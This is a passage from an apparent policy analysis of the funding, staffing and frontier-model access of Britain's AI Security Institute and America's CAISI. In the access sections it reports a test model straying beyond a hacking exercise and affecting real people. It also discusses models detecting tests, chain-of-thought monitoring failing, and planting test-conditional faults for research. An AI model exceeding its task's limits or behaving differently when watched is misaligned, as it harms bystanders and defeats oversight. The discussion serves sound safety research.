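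IFP based its estimate on the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year, close to the 2027 request, and could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. A CAISI able to do everything in the plan would cost $84 million. Of that, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to running tests and monitoring the field, and $10.2 million to sharing the results and working with industry and other countries. Another $3.5 million would go to bringing expertise into government, partly through joint work on subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The rest would pay for support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

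IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $3.5 million pays for ten people, who would also have to run hackathons and other programmes. Some fundamental work could be done under other headings. For example, IFP says that detecting hidden backdoors in a model is still an open research problem that could occupy many more staff. Even so, a fully funded CAISI of this kind would mainly be a bigger and better testing centre.

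The FAS proposal for a "CAISI+" comes closer to what a public Bell Labs would need. It would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. The money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff, emergency assessments for the president, and a computing facility secure enough to hold companies' unreleased models. Alignment and control research would be one of its core functions. Technical research would occupy 40–60% of all staff, though that category includes evaluations.

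FAS also addresses how long the funding should last, which the other estimates mostly don't. It asks for a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, a five-year authorisation, and an independent review after three years. This would be a large improvement on annual votes. But three years is early to judge fundamental research, and a review then would probably favour teams that had built something visible. Congress would also have to give up some of its yearly control over the money, and it may be less willing to do that than to provide an extra $50 million.

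### Spending per researcher, and beside a company

AISI's budget is large for the number of people it employs. Its £66 million a year comes to £440,000 per employee, or £660,000 per technical employee, if it has 100 technical staff and 50 people in policy and operations. The 100 is slightly below the number AISI reports, and the 50 is a guess. These figures include computing and grants to outsiders, so they are much higher than anyone's salary.

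£660,000 is about $890,000 at the exchange rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. FAS's plan for CAISI+ works out at between $840,000 and $1.03 million per technical employee, if the lowest budget goes with the smallest staff and the highest with the largest. AISI already spends about as much per researcher as American advocates think a well-equipped institute should, so a shortage of such funding is not its main problem.

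AISI is tiny compared with a leading developer, though. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025. At that rate, it would spend about $13.4 billion a year, roughly 150 times AISI's $89 million. Even if AISI spent the whole £120 million in a single year, that would be less than 2% of OpenAI's spending. The gap is probably larger now, because the OpenAI figure is older.

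The comparison exaggerates AISI's disadvantage in one respect. Most of a developer's research spending goes on building more capable models, and much of that is the cost of computing. A theorist working on debate needs far less. A comparison with OpenAI's alignment spending would be fairer, but its research total does not list that separately. Still, at a ratio of 150 to 1, a public institute cannot repeat a company's large experiments and should choose questions that don't need money on that scale.

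### Growing budgets and short commitments

Budgets have grown in Britain. In the United States, budget requests have grown, but CAISI's appropriation has been flat for three years, and the extra money it had in 2025 and 2026 was a loan.

There are reasonable arguments for short commitments. AI changes so quickly that a ten-year programme designed in 2023 might now be studying the wrong systems. Short commitments also let a government increase a budget quickly when it becomes worried, as Britain did in October 2026. Money guaranteed for the 2030s might arrive after the decisive work on alignment is over. Two or three years of funding at a time may be enough for an institute whose job is to test each new model.

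An institute funded through short commitments has to keep justifying its renewal. AISI has done this well by briefing ministers, testing new models and working on standards, but these tasks take up its researchers' time. The work that protects its budget therefore competes with its fundamental research. The cancelled grant round is consistent with this, but AISI's loss of several alignment researchers could explain it equally well.

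A permanent job and tolerant managers can partly make up for insecure funding, as they did for Phillips. A determined researcher at CAISI might likewise start with an open-weight model and a little computing time, but only if managers could spare them from urgent work. That is difficult in a centre with $10 million and a long list of tasks.

In Britain, the length of the commitment is a bigger obstacle than the amount. At AISI's average of £440,000 per employee, a team of 30 alignment researchers would cost about £13 million a year, or £66 million over five years, which is a little over half of the October addition. The government could set this money aside now to protect the group, although a later government could still take it back. The same team in the United States would cost about $18 million a year, more than CAISI's whole 2026 appropriation, so CAISI would need a larger budget before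 a longer commitment would help much.

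## Hiring, pay and the mix of theorists and engineers

Money for 30 alignment researchers is useful only if AISI can hire them. AISI has largely overcome slow recruitment, one of the two usual objections to public institutes. The other is low pay, and AISI does pay far less than AI companies. But its bigger difficulty in 2026 was keeping its senior alignment researchers, and those who left together did not go to companies.

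### How AISI hires

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires British departments to appoint civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition, a principle that goes back to the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854. Open competitions take time because a department has to advertise the post, publish its criteria and assess every applicant against them. Leading AI researchers are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

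The Act lets the Commission, which regulates recruitment, exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. In *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*, Owen, the Commission's chief executive, gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit. A department must show that open competition would not work for the post and that it cannot find the skills among existing civil servants. It can then usually make the appointment itself, for up to two years. It needs the Commission's approval for a longer term, for a second exception for the same person within 12 months, or for pay above a threshold, which was £97,000 in 2024. Senior technical staff at AISI earn more than that, so seeking approval separately for each candidate could have delayed much of its hiring.

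AISI took the problem to the Commission in 2024, and they piloted "class approvals". The Commission approved a type of post and a way of filling it, and AISI could then hire a small number of people within those limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews, and AISI reported regularly on how it used the approvals. The Commission later expanded the pilot, raised the department's allowance of exceptions and offered the same approach to other organisations. Both bodies had an interest in calling the pilot a success, but AISI did go on to build a large technical team.

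The conditions for foreigners depend on how the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises a job. In April 2026 its advert *Research Scientist, AISI* offered posts by open competition, without visa sponsorship, and mainly to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and Europeans with settled status. By November it was offering on its *Careers* page to sponsor visas and hire almost any nationality for technical roles. This matters because the field is international. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, is a 25-year-old American who chose the job over San Francisco, The New York Times reported.

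Some posts also need security clearance. The common levels usually require two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. These rules make it hard to hire people new to Britain for work on biological weapons. Hiring them for alignment theory should be easier, since most of it uses no secret material.

### How CAISI hires

CAISI recruits under NIST's version of the federal rules. NIST groups its jobs into a few broad pay bands instead of the 15 narrow grades most agencies use, so its managers have more say over starting salaries. But federal law caps ordinary salaries at a little under $200,000. Direct-hire authority lets an agency fill jobs that need scarce skills by making an offer to a qualified person without the usual ranking of applicants.

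The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets universities and some non-profits lend people to an agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. A borrowed researcher can stay on the home institution's payroll, which makes the federal pay ceiling less of an obstacle. Most of these rules don't apply to staff at a contractor-operated laboratory such as Sandia, because they are not civil servants.

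In December 2025 CAISI published a call for experts to join it through federal jobs, guest research posts or collaborations with non-profits. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, and specialists in cybersecurity, biosecurity and measurement. The work on offer closely resembled CAISI's official tasks and did not include alignment theory. NIST is used to hosting visitors, and its physics laboratory has more associates than federal employees. A university mathematician could in principle spend two years at CAISI on a difficult theorem, but would first have to persuade its managers that the theorem was related to their tasks.

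### What the jobs pay

Civil-service grades hold down basic salaries at AISI, but a "technical talent allowance" roughly doubles them. In the April 2026 advertisement, basic pay ranged from £42,495 at the lowest of three levels to £68,770 at the highest, and the allowance brought the total to between £85,000 and £135,000. The total range was the same in May 2024, when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, so inflation had reduced its real value over those two years. AISI also contributes 28.97% of basic salary to a pension, or almost £20,000 a year at the highest level.

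The table compares these salaries with those in two AI Security Institute job advertisements, *Research Scientist CAST Propensity* and *Director AISI*, and with the salary for a post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

| Post | Date | Yearly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI research scientist | April 2026 | £85,000–£135,000 | AI Security Institute |
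| AISI research scientist studying unintended model behaviour | December 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 | AI Security Institute |
| AISI strategy post | March 2026 | £54,415 | AI Security Institute |
| AISI director | June 2026 | £100,000–£162,500 | AI Security Institute |
| Two-year post at the Turing Institute | June 2026 | £45,505–£51,465 | Alan Turing Institute |
| Company offers that AISI staff turned down | May 2026 | Multimillion-dollar packages | The New York Times |

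Apart from its senior leaders, nobody at AISI earns more than £145,000 (about $195,000), which is very close to the American federal pay ceiling. A company package of $2 million is about ten times as much. Not every job at an AI company pays this well, and such packages often include shares whose value could fall.

Public employees may also have to give up shares they already own. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair and co-founder, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that its value could soon reach $900 billion. Hogarth called the choice "expensive". Few recruits will lose that much, but anyone who has worked at a leading AI company for a few years may have to consider giving up shares.

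### Who joined and who left

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff by June 2026, according to its job advertisement *Chief Research Officer*. It had built that team in about two and a half years. CAISI had less than a third as many staff as AISI in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the same article described CAISI's experts as among the strongest technical people in Washington.

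Both institutes hired senior researchers from the companies. Geoffrey Irving had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before starting at AISI in April 2024. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became CAISI's head of AI safety. Both helped start research on aligning a model by having it break its reasoning into parts. Irving told the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that they were colleagues at OpenAI in 2017, when Christiano was already sketching ways to do this.

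Some of AISI's senior people did not stay long. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, 2024). Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced the director, Oliver Ilott, in September 2025 (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). By the end of November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed its letter to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Yarin Gal, a research director, had also left by then.

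Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

CAISI's leaders changed even faster. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

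For fundamental research, the most serious loss was the group that left AISI's alignment team to help found Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit. It launched under the name Sequent and was in the news by mid-June 2026 (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*). Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts went, and more of the team followed. These people had chosen the problems and run the grants, so losing them mattered more than the handful of departures that any technical staff of over 100 would normally see.

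That same month, AISI was looking to replace senior leaders, including a chief research officer with a substantial record of original work in frontier AI, who would lead the institute alongside the director. This is close to Kelly's rule that researchers should run research. In October it was also inviting applications from research directors. Its one alignment vacancy was for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents, which is useful but would not replace a group of theorists.

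### Whether pay decides the matter

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical people into government despite its lower salaries, which suggests that pay alone doesn't decide where AI researchers work. But this evidence is biased because it comes from the people who accepted. Some candidates presumably looked at the salary and never applied, and others may have taken a company's offer. AISI's record shows that a public institute can find 100 people who will accept lower pay, but not that it can hire whoever it wants.

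Irving could have worked almost anywhere, and neither his move to AISI nor his departure from it looks like a search for a higher salary. In *Why I joined AISI*, he explained that he left DeepMind because he thought coordination between AI developers and the rest of society was important and neglected. He expected to give up most technical research, which he believed belonged in companies with large models. According to *Reflections on AISI*, he came to think this was wrong, because safety teams inside companies were trying only a narrow range of approaches. He left AISI for family reasons and started a nonprofit.

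Resolution says its founders decided against joining a company because the nonprofit might need to warn the public loudly if alignment turns out to be very difficult, and because company researchers tend to get drawn into urgent work on current models. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, largely so that it can use AI systems to speed up its research. A founder who wants that much computing power may care more about the research budget than about salaries.

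Pay probably matters less for theorists than for engineers. An engineer who can run large training jobs can choose from several rich companies. A complexity theorist has fewer such offers because, as Irving told 80,000 Hours, the leading companies say they want to do more theory but have not built large theory teams. The theorist's alternative is often a university, and AISI's salary looks generous next to the Turing Institute's. Fundamental theory is therefore one of the better fields for a government competing for talent on a civil-service budget. That advantage would shrink if the companies started hiring theorists in large numbers.

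Besides money, AISI can offer early access to several leading models, plenty of computing power, direct influence on government, and opportunities to publish, according to its careers page. But AISI keeps a lot of its research private, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, The New York Times reported. In June 2026, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, a restriction that would matter to a researcher who accepts a lower salary for the freedom to publish.

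The AI Security Institute's idea of a good recruit may also put off some theorists. The institute promises "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure", which would have suited many people at Bell Labs, but on the same page it asks for pragmatists who track what influences decisions "and drop work that doesn't". A theorist trying to repair the rules of debate might influence no decision for five years, and a manager who took that instruction literally would have to tell them to stop, though it is sensible for someone briefing ministers.

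### Whether two-year tours suit fundamental research

Some of AISI's staff think of their jobs as a government "tour of duty", which fits the institute's early contracts. In May 2024 it advertised technical posts lasting 12 to 24 months. That August, Stuart (2024), the head of the Civil Service Commission, reminded departments that hiring exceptions can first be approved for no more than two years, because they are supposed to meet a temporary need. Loans of staff to American agencies also have an initial limit of two years.

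Short tours let people try government without giving up a career elsewhere, and they give the institute recent knowledge of how companies build models. People who go back to a company can also bring the institute's methods with them, much as Bell Labs staff took theirs to Western Electric's plants.

But they are a poor basis for a long research programme. A team of 30 people on two-year terms has to replace 15 of them every year. A five-year problem would pass through three sets of researchers, and each would need time to learn why earlier attempts had failed. People also have a reason to choose problems they can finish before their contract ends, and Hall's work on his laser at NIST would not have fitted into two years.

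Research on debate has developed for years even though its researchers keep changing jobs, because Irving provided the continuity. He worked on it at OpenAI, oversaw research on it at AISI, and has now taken the wider problem of supervising very capable models to Resolution. Short tours work well enough for fundamental research if a few people carry the same problem from one employer to the next. An institute that hosts them for two years gets some of the credit and some of the results but, unlike AT&T with Bell Labs, it does not get a laboratory that can lose a good scientist and carry on with the programme.

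Training suffers too. Resolution does not plan to hire early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced ones. A public institute could train these researchers in its own version of "Kelly College". Irving recommended AISI to younger researchers partly because they could learn from leading scientists there. If both the students and the teachers leave after two years, the institute will spend much of its time training people for other employers, which may help the field but is expensive for the institute.

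A mixture of contracts would fix much of this. Tours suit testers and engineers whose knowledge of current models goes out of date quickly. A small permanent group could continue work on long-term problems, with visitors joining for a year or two. The merit rule allows this, because open competition can lead to a permanent post. NIST already combines permanent scientists with visitors, although its 2025 staff dismissals will have made some applicants doubt how permanent a federal job is.

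### Scientists, engineers and theorists on the same projects

AISI puts scientists and engineers together. According to the April 2026 advertisement, scientists in its research unit choose the questions and design experiments, research engineers build prototypes, and software engineers keep the underlying systems reliable. Engineering is also a serious activity in its own right there. In June 2026 the institute published the methods behind its large-scale testing to accompany its Inspect software, as described in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

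For example, the AI Security Institute recruited both scientists and engineers for its Model Transparency team through one advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, and welcomed candidates anywhere on the "spectrum" between them. The team studies how to tell what a model is really doing, partly by examining the calculations inside it. The scientists had to be good at finding flaws in arguments that a model is safe, and experience with probing (testing whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information) was a bonus. The engineers had to scale up the experiments and automate as much of the process as they could. Joseph Bloom led the team and Irving advised it.

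The arrangement described in the advertisement is very like the one at Bell Labs. Daily practice may be messier, but the two jobs depend on each other so closely that it is hard to see how the team could have kept them apart.

Model Transparency mixes experimenters with engineers, but the Bell Labs recipe also needs theorists. Irving saw the benefit of combining theorists with experimenters at OpenAI, where Beth Barnes ran debates between people about physics problems, with a judge who did not know the answers. She found flaws in the rules, fixed them and tried again until she reached the obfuscated arguments problem, which she could not fix but which gave the theorists something precise to solve.

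AISI had some of that contact while Irving was there, because he worked on alignment theory and also advised most of the experimental teams. It is less clear that its theorists and engineers shared projects. The large training experiments on debate took place mainly at Google DeepMind. Resolution says the alignment team's work with Timaeus, a separate start-up that studies how neural networks learn, convinced its founders to combine theory and experiment in one organisation. AISI's theorists had found some of their closest partners outside the institute, and several left to work with those partners full time.

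## Access to frontier models and computing power

AISI's theorists can prove theorems about debate without using a model, but its experimenters need models to study, and a few companies own the best ones. Bell Labs could inspect the telephone network because the same company owned both. A public institute's access depends on what a developer agrees to, and in September 2026 AISI found that a foreign government could also restrict that access.

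### Six levels of access

Any customer can send questions to a released model. This lowest level of access is enough to test whether debate helps human judges, and it was all Carro and colleagues needed for their experiments with Claude Opus 4.5. It isn't enough to learn what a model would do without safeguards, because a refusal hides both what the model can do and what it is inclined to do.

At the next level, the developer turns off safeguards, such as the separate programs that block dangerous requests. AISI had this access when it gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI deliberately allowed internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise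 in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The test showed that a very capable model does not always stay within the limits of its task, but it could not establish why the model strayed. Even if a model writes that it believes its targets are part of a simulation, that doesn't prove it would have stopped had it known they were real.

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples that the researcher chooses. It can help show whether a model that scores badly has an ability the test missed. If training on a few dozen worked examples greatly raises its score on new problems, the model probably had the ability already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it. But fine-tuning doesn't show whether the original model held back on purpose or misunderstood the task.

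The fourth level is reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word of its answer. At each stage of the calculation, they form a long list, or vector, h. To build a simple probe, researchers can collect these vectors from prompts that are obviously tests and from prompts in ordinary use, then look for a vector w and a constant b such that w·h + b is positive for the test prompts and negative for the others. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about whether a prompt is a test. This does not show whether the model behaves differently because of that information.

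To settle that, researchers have to change the activations. They can remove the part of h that lies along w, run the model again, and see whether its behaviour changes. Anyone who holds the weights can do this and repeat it on exactly the same model years later. The weights alone don't show which part of the training produced a behaviour, because they are only the end product.

An institute that holds model weights must also protect them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian in October 2026 that the AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An institute with copies of several companies' best models would be an even more attractive target than any one company.

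At the highest level of access, researchers study or alter the training itself. They can train a model twice, changing only what the training rewards, and compare the results. This could show whether rewarding wins in debate produces honest debaters, which AISI has to assume in its safety case sketch. Researchers still couldn't tell from the experiment whether the result would hold for a model far more capable than any that exists.

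AISI and CAISI get models with safeguards reduced or removed, so they have at least the second level of access. They mostly lack the highest level because companies don't share their training methods.

### Testing before release and long research

Pre-deployment access suits testing for faults better than fundamental research, even when the model and the level of access are the same. Testers work to the developer's release date because the developer wants to hear about faults in time to fix them. They may also be studying a version that the developer will change before release.

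Long research projects need access to an unchanged model for a year or more, permission to investigate unexpected results, and freedom to publish. Phillips's group at NIST needed about a year to explain why its atoms were colder than expected. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. A team that had access to models only in the weeks before release would have to move on before it understood any of them.

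AISI does sometimes keep investigating an unexpected result. It first reported the behaviour of Mythos 5 on 4 August. On 23 October it published a further, independent report alongside Anthropic's own, which examined all nine runs. Eleven weeks is short for research, though longer than a test usually takes. The follow-up shows that a testing agreement can lead to scientific work if both sides want to know what happened.

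### What the companies have agreed to

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that changing this would take legislation. At the end of November 2026 the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluations, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

CAISI also works by agreement with developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements announced on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Commerce secretary's instructions and the president's AI Action Plan. A new administration could presumably change the terms again, which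 would be a problem for research that lasts longer than a presidential term.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often turned safeguards down or off for these tests. The agreements also let CAISI test models in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. Forty evaluations in the two and a half years since the institute's creation is more than one a month, which is impressive for such a small centre but can't leave its staff much time to investigate anything odd they notice. Few outsiders can follow up the results either, because in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

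AISI's arrangement with Google DeepMind comes closest to providing access for fundamental research. It has two parts, both announced in December 2025. The first is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), a broad, voluntary agreement that is not legally binding. It gives AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. The agreement runs for 36 months, which is about as far ahead as AISI can count on its own funding.

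The second part is a research agreement between Google DeepMind and AISI itself. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, write that it extends their work together from testing to "more foundational" research. The company is to share proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two teams will do joint studies and publish the results. Isaac and Larter list three subjects:

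- how to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers
- how models can harm people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly
- how AI might affect the economy, which the teams will study by simulating real work tasks

The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* names only the first and third of these as initial subjects. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the one closest to the alignment team's concerns, and it raises the good fundamental question of whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drives its answer. Monitoring works only if it does, and training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning might teach a model to write one thing and do another. Outsiders can study this on open-weight models. Researchers with access to a developer's data could also check whether the problem grew as a frontier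 model was trained, if "data" turns out to include training records.

The partnership also raises the question of whether AISI can test its partner's models objectively. When Fortune (2025) asked about this, William Isaac of Google DeepMind did not answer directly. He said the research was a separate relationship, that it concerned future questions rather than current models, and that neither side paid the other. The promise to publish is a better safeguard than the absence of payment, because access is worth as much as money to a research institute.

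### September and October 2026

In June 2026, the United States had already put temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its more heavily safeguarded version, Fable 5, which in effect banned foreign users from both, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Commerce Department worried that people could get around the safeguards. It later lifted the restrictions.

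On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Citing the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI before a release. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could have the model for now and that it was working with the US government to widen access. In the same week AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI put in its "critical" category for hacking ability. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

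AISI lost less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the generally available Fable 5.1, with looser safeguards on subjects such as biology and hacking. AISI could presumably still question Fable 5.1 like any other customer. It lacked the second level of access, on the subjects where that matters most. This was a serious loss for a study of hacking, but a study of debate could have gone ahead with Fable 5.1.

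Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, the day President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham met in New York, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the administration made this request "because they're American companies" and had the same policy for every new frontier model. If so, American testers must have seen Astra before AISI did.

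The security argument is reasonable, but it justifies a short delay in access at most, and it applies poorly to research unrelated to hacking. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and a government might want to fix its own systems before anyone else, even an ally, can search them for flaws.

Reports differ on how far the White House was responsible for Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the restriction, while Politico said only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the White House's request so far. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it was following an instruction or anticipating one.

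On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) attributes this to work with the developers and the US government.

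The interruption lasted 17 days if it began with Politico's report, or about six weeks if it began with Mythos 5.1 and that model was among those AISI was testing on 12 October.

The usual worry about voluntary access is that a company will stop cooperating once testing becomes inconvenient. In this case AISI also depended on the goodwill of a foreign government. A British law requiring access would not have solved this problem, because the companies would then have faced contradictory demands from two governments. Even the December agreement with Google DeepMind may not have protected AISI's access. The Telegraph listed the company among those whose models AISI could see again, although most reports of the original request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent is the legal party to the agreement with the British government.

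The quick reversal, however, is evidence that being part of government can help an institute get access. Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes, according to The Telegraph, and he succeeded while the two governments were openly disagreeing about how to regulate AI. A university laboratory would have struggled to get a minister to take up its case with the White House. But British lobbying may not fully explain the reversal. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force had told developers to report security incidents, so the administration may have been becoming more open to outside scrutiny anyway.

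The reversal restored AISI's access but did not give it a right to that access. Another ban could hurt testers most, because 17 days can be all the time they have before a release. A three-year research project could absorb a 17-day delay, but a ban that also covered released models, as the one in June did, could stop an experiment halfway through. A research manager who has seen access withdrawn and restored will be reluctant to plan a long programme around a model that only its developer holds.

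### Open-weight models

Researchers who download an open-weight model can fine-tune it, read and change its activations, and keep it for as long as they like, which gives them every level of access except the last. A few organisations, such as the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, also publish the training data and intermediate versions of their models, though those models are well behind the frontier.

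According to the AI Security Institute, the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The current lag was measured on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A lag of that size makes open-weight models a poor substitute in pre-release testing, which aims to learn about one particular new model, but it matters much less in long research projects. Suppose a team starts a two-year project today using the newest closed model. When the project ends, its results will be about a model that is 24 months old. If the team uses an open-weight model instead, the results will be about one with the abilities of a closed model 28 to 31 months old. Both models will be out of date, and in either case the team will have to hope that its findings generalize.

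AISI measured hacking, but the lag could be larger for the abilities that matter most to alignment, such as planning over long periods or noticing a test. Two models with equal abilities can also behave very differently because their developers trained them differently. Researchers therefore can't infer much about how often Claude lies to its users from a finding that GLM-5.2 rarely does, though a new way to detect hidden knowledge may well carry over from GLM-5.2 to Claude.

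The supply of open-weight models is also uncertain. Companies publish weights because it serves their interests, and they may stop if their models become more dangerous or more profitable. Researchers would keep the old models, but these would fall further behind the frontier every month.

### Training models on public computers

An institute that trains its own models has the highest level of access to them, but they are much weaker than frontier models. Britain has two large public supercomputers for AI research. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors, and Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel processors.

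The *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call for proposals from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, offers each project between 50,000 and 1.4 million processor-hours on Isambard-AI over six or twelve months. The largest award equals 160 processors running all year, or about 3% of the machine.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens (pieces of words) takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. If each processor performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 1.4 million processor-hours provide about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly enough to train one model with 30 billion parameters on 11 trillion tokens, or 100 models with 3 billion parameters each on 1.1 trillion tokens per model. The real totals would be lower because some runs always fail.

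For fundamental research, the hundred small models may be more useful. A team could train many versions of a model, changing one thing at a time, to see which change causes an unwanted behavior. It could also plant a fault, for example by training a model to behave well only when a prompt looks like a test, and then ask a second team to find it without telling them what it is. The first team would know the right answer, which nobody does for a frontier model. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident, and some faults may appear only in larger models.

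Plans from 2024 gave AISI a share of Isambard-AI, separate from the time that research councils allocate. AISI's home page describes its computing resources as "substantial" but gives no figure. If its share were a tenth of the machine, it would have about 4.8 million processor-hours a year, more than three of the largest research awards combined. That would be enough to run a serious programme of experiments on small models, but not to train anything close to a frontier model, because the leading companies' computing clusters are many times larger than the whole of Isambard-AI.

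Outside researchers who want to study alignment face more competition. The UKRI call prioritises uses of AI in science, such as fusion energy and medical research. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that companies backed by Sovereign AI, a £500 million government programme, also have dedicated access to the supercomputer. The same public computers therefore have to serve scientific discovery, economic growth and AI safety, with safety the least prominent.

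### Working inside the companies

A public institute could instead send its researchers to work inside a company, where the frontier models, training records and engineers already are. In principle this offers all six levels. Research on debate came fairly close to this arrangement, since AISI's theorists had collaborators at Google DeepMind.

The company would decide what a visitor could see, and would probably want to check a paper before publication. It would also have little reason to host a project that might embarrass it. Working in San Francisco would not protect a British researcher from American export policy either, since the June restrictions applied to foreign nationals, not just foreign countries. Placements probably work best for a narrow question that both sides want answered, such as how a particular behavior developed during training.

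Instead of sending a researcher, an institute could also send the company a program that measures a model's activations. The company could run it on its own machines and share only the agreed measurements. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. If such methods become reliable, they could provide the fourth level of access without the company handing over weights. They are better suited to experiments that a team can specify in advance than to open-ended exploration, in which researchers use each result to decide what to try next.

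### Which questions need the newest model

Researchers can study many fundamental questions, including the theoretical ones about debate, without a frontier model. For questions about method, such as whether a probe can detect a lie or a critic can improve a judge, they need a reasonably capable model but not the latest one.

The newest models matter more for finding problems than for solving them. Mythos 5 strayed outside its exercise in a routine test, not one designed to look for such behaviour, because AISI had given a very capable model a hard task and an internet connection. The following month Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests. An institute that studied only older models would have missed the behaviour, or learned of it from someone else. Access to the newest models offers the same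 advantage that Arno Penzias saw in Bell Labs' "problem-rich" environment. Once someone has described such a problem, researchers can do much of the work of explaining it on open-weight models, provided those models show the same behaviour.

Some questions are about how results change from one model to the next. For example, AISI expressed doubt in its letter to the prime minister about whether current safety techniques will work on much more capable systems. Those systems don't exist yet, so access to today's best model would not settle the question. Researchers could apply one technique to a series of increasingly capable models and see whether the technique becomes less effective. Most of the models would be old, but the newest would matter a great deal, because a technique that had worked on every earlier model might start to fail there.

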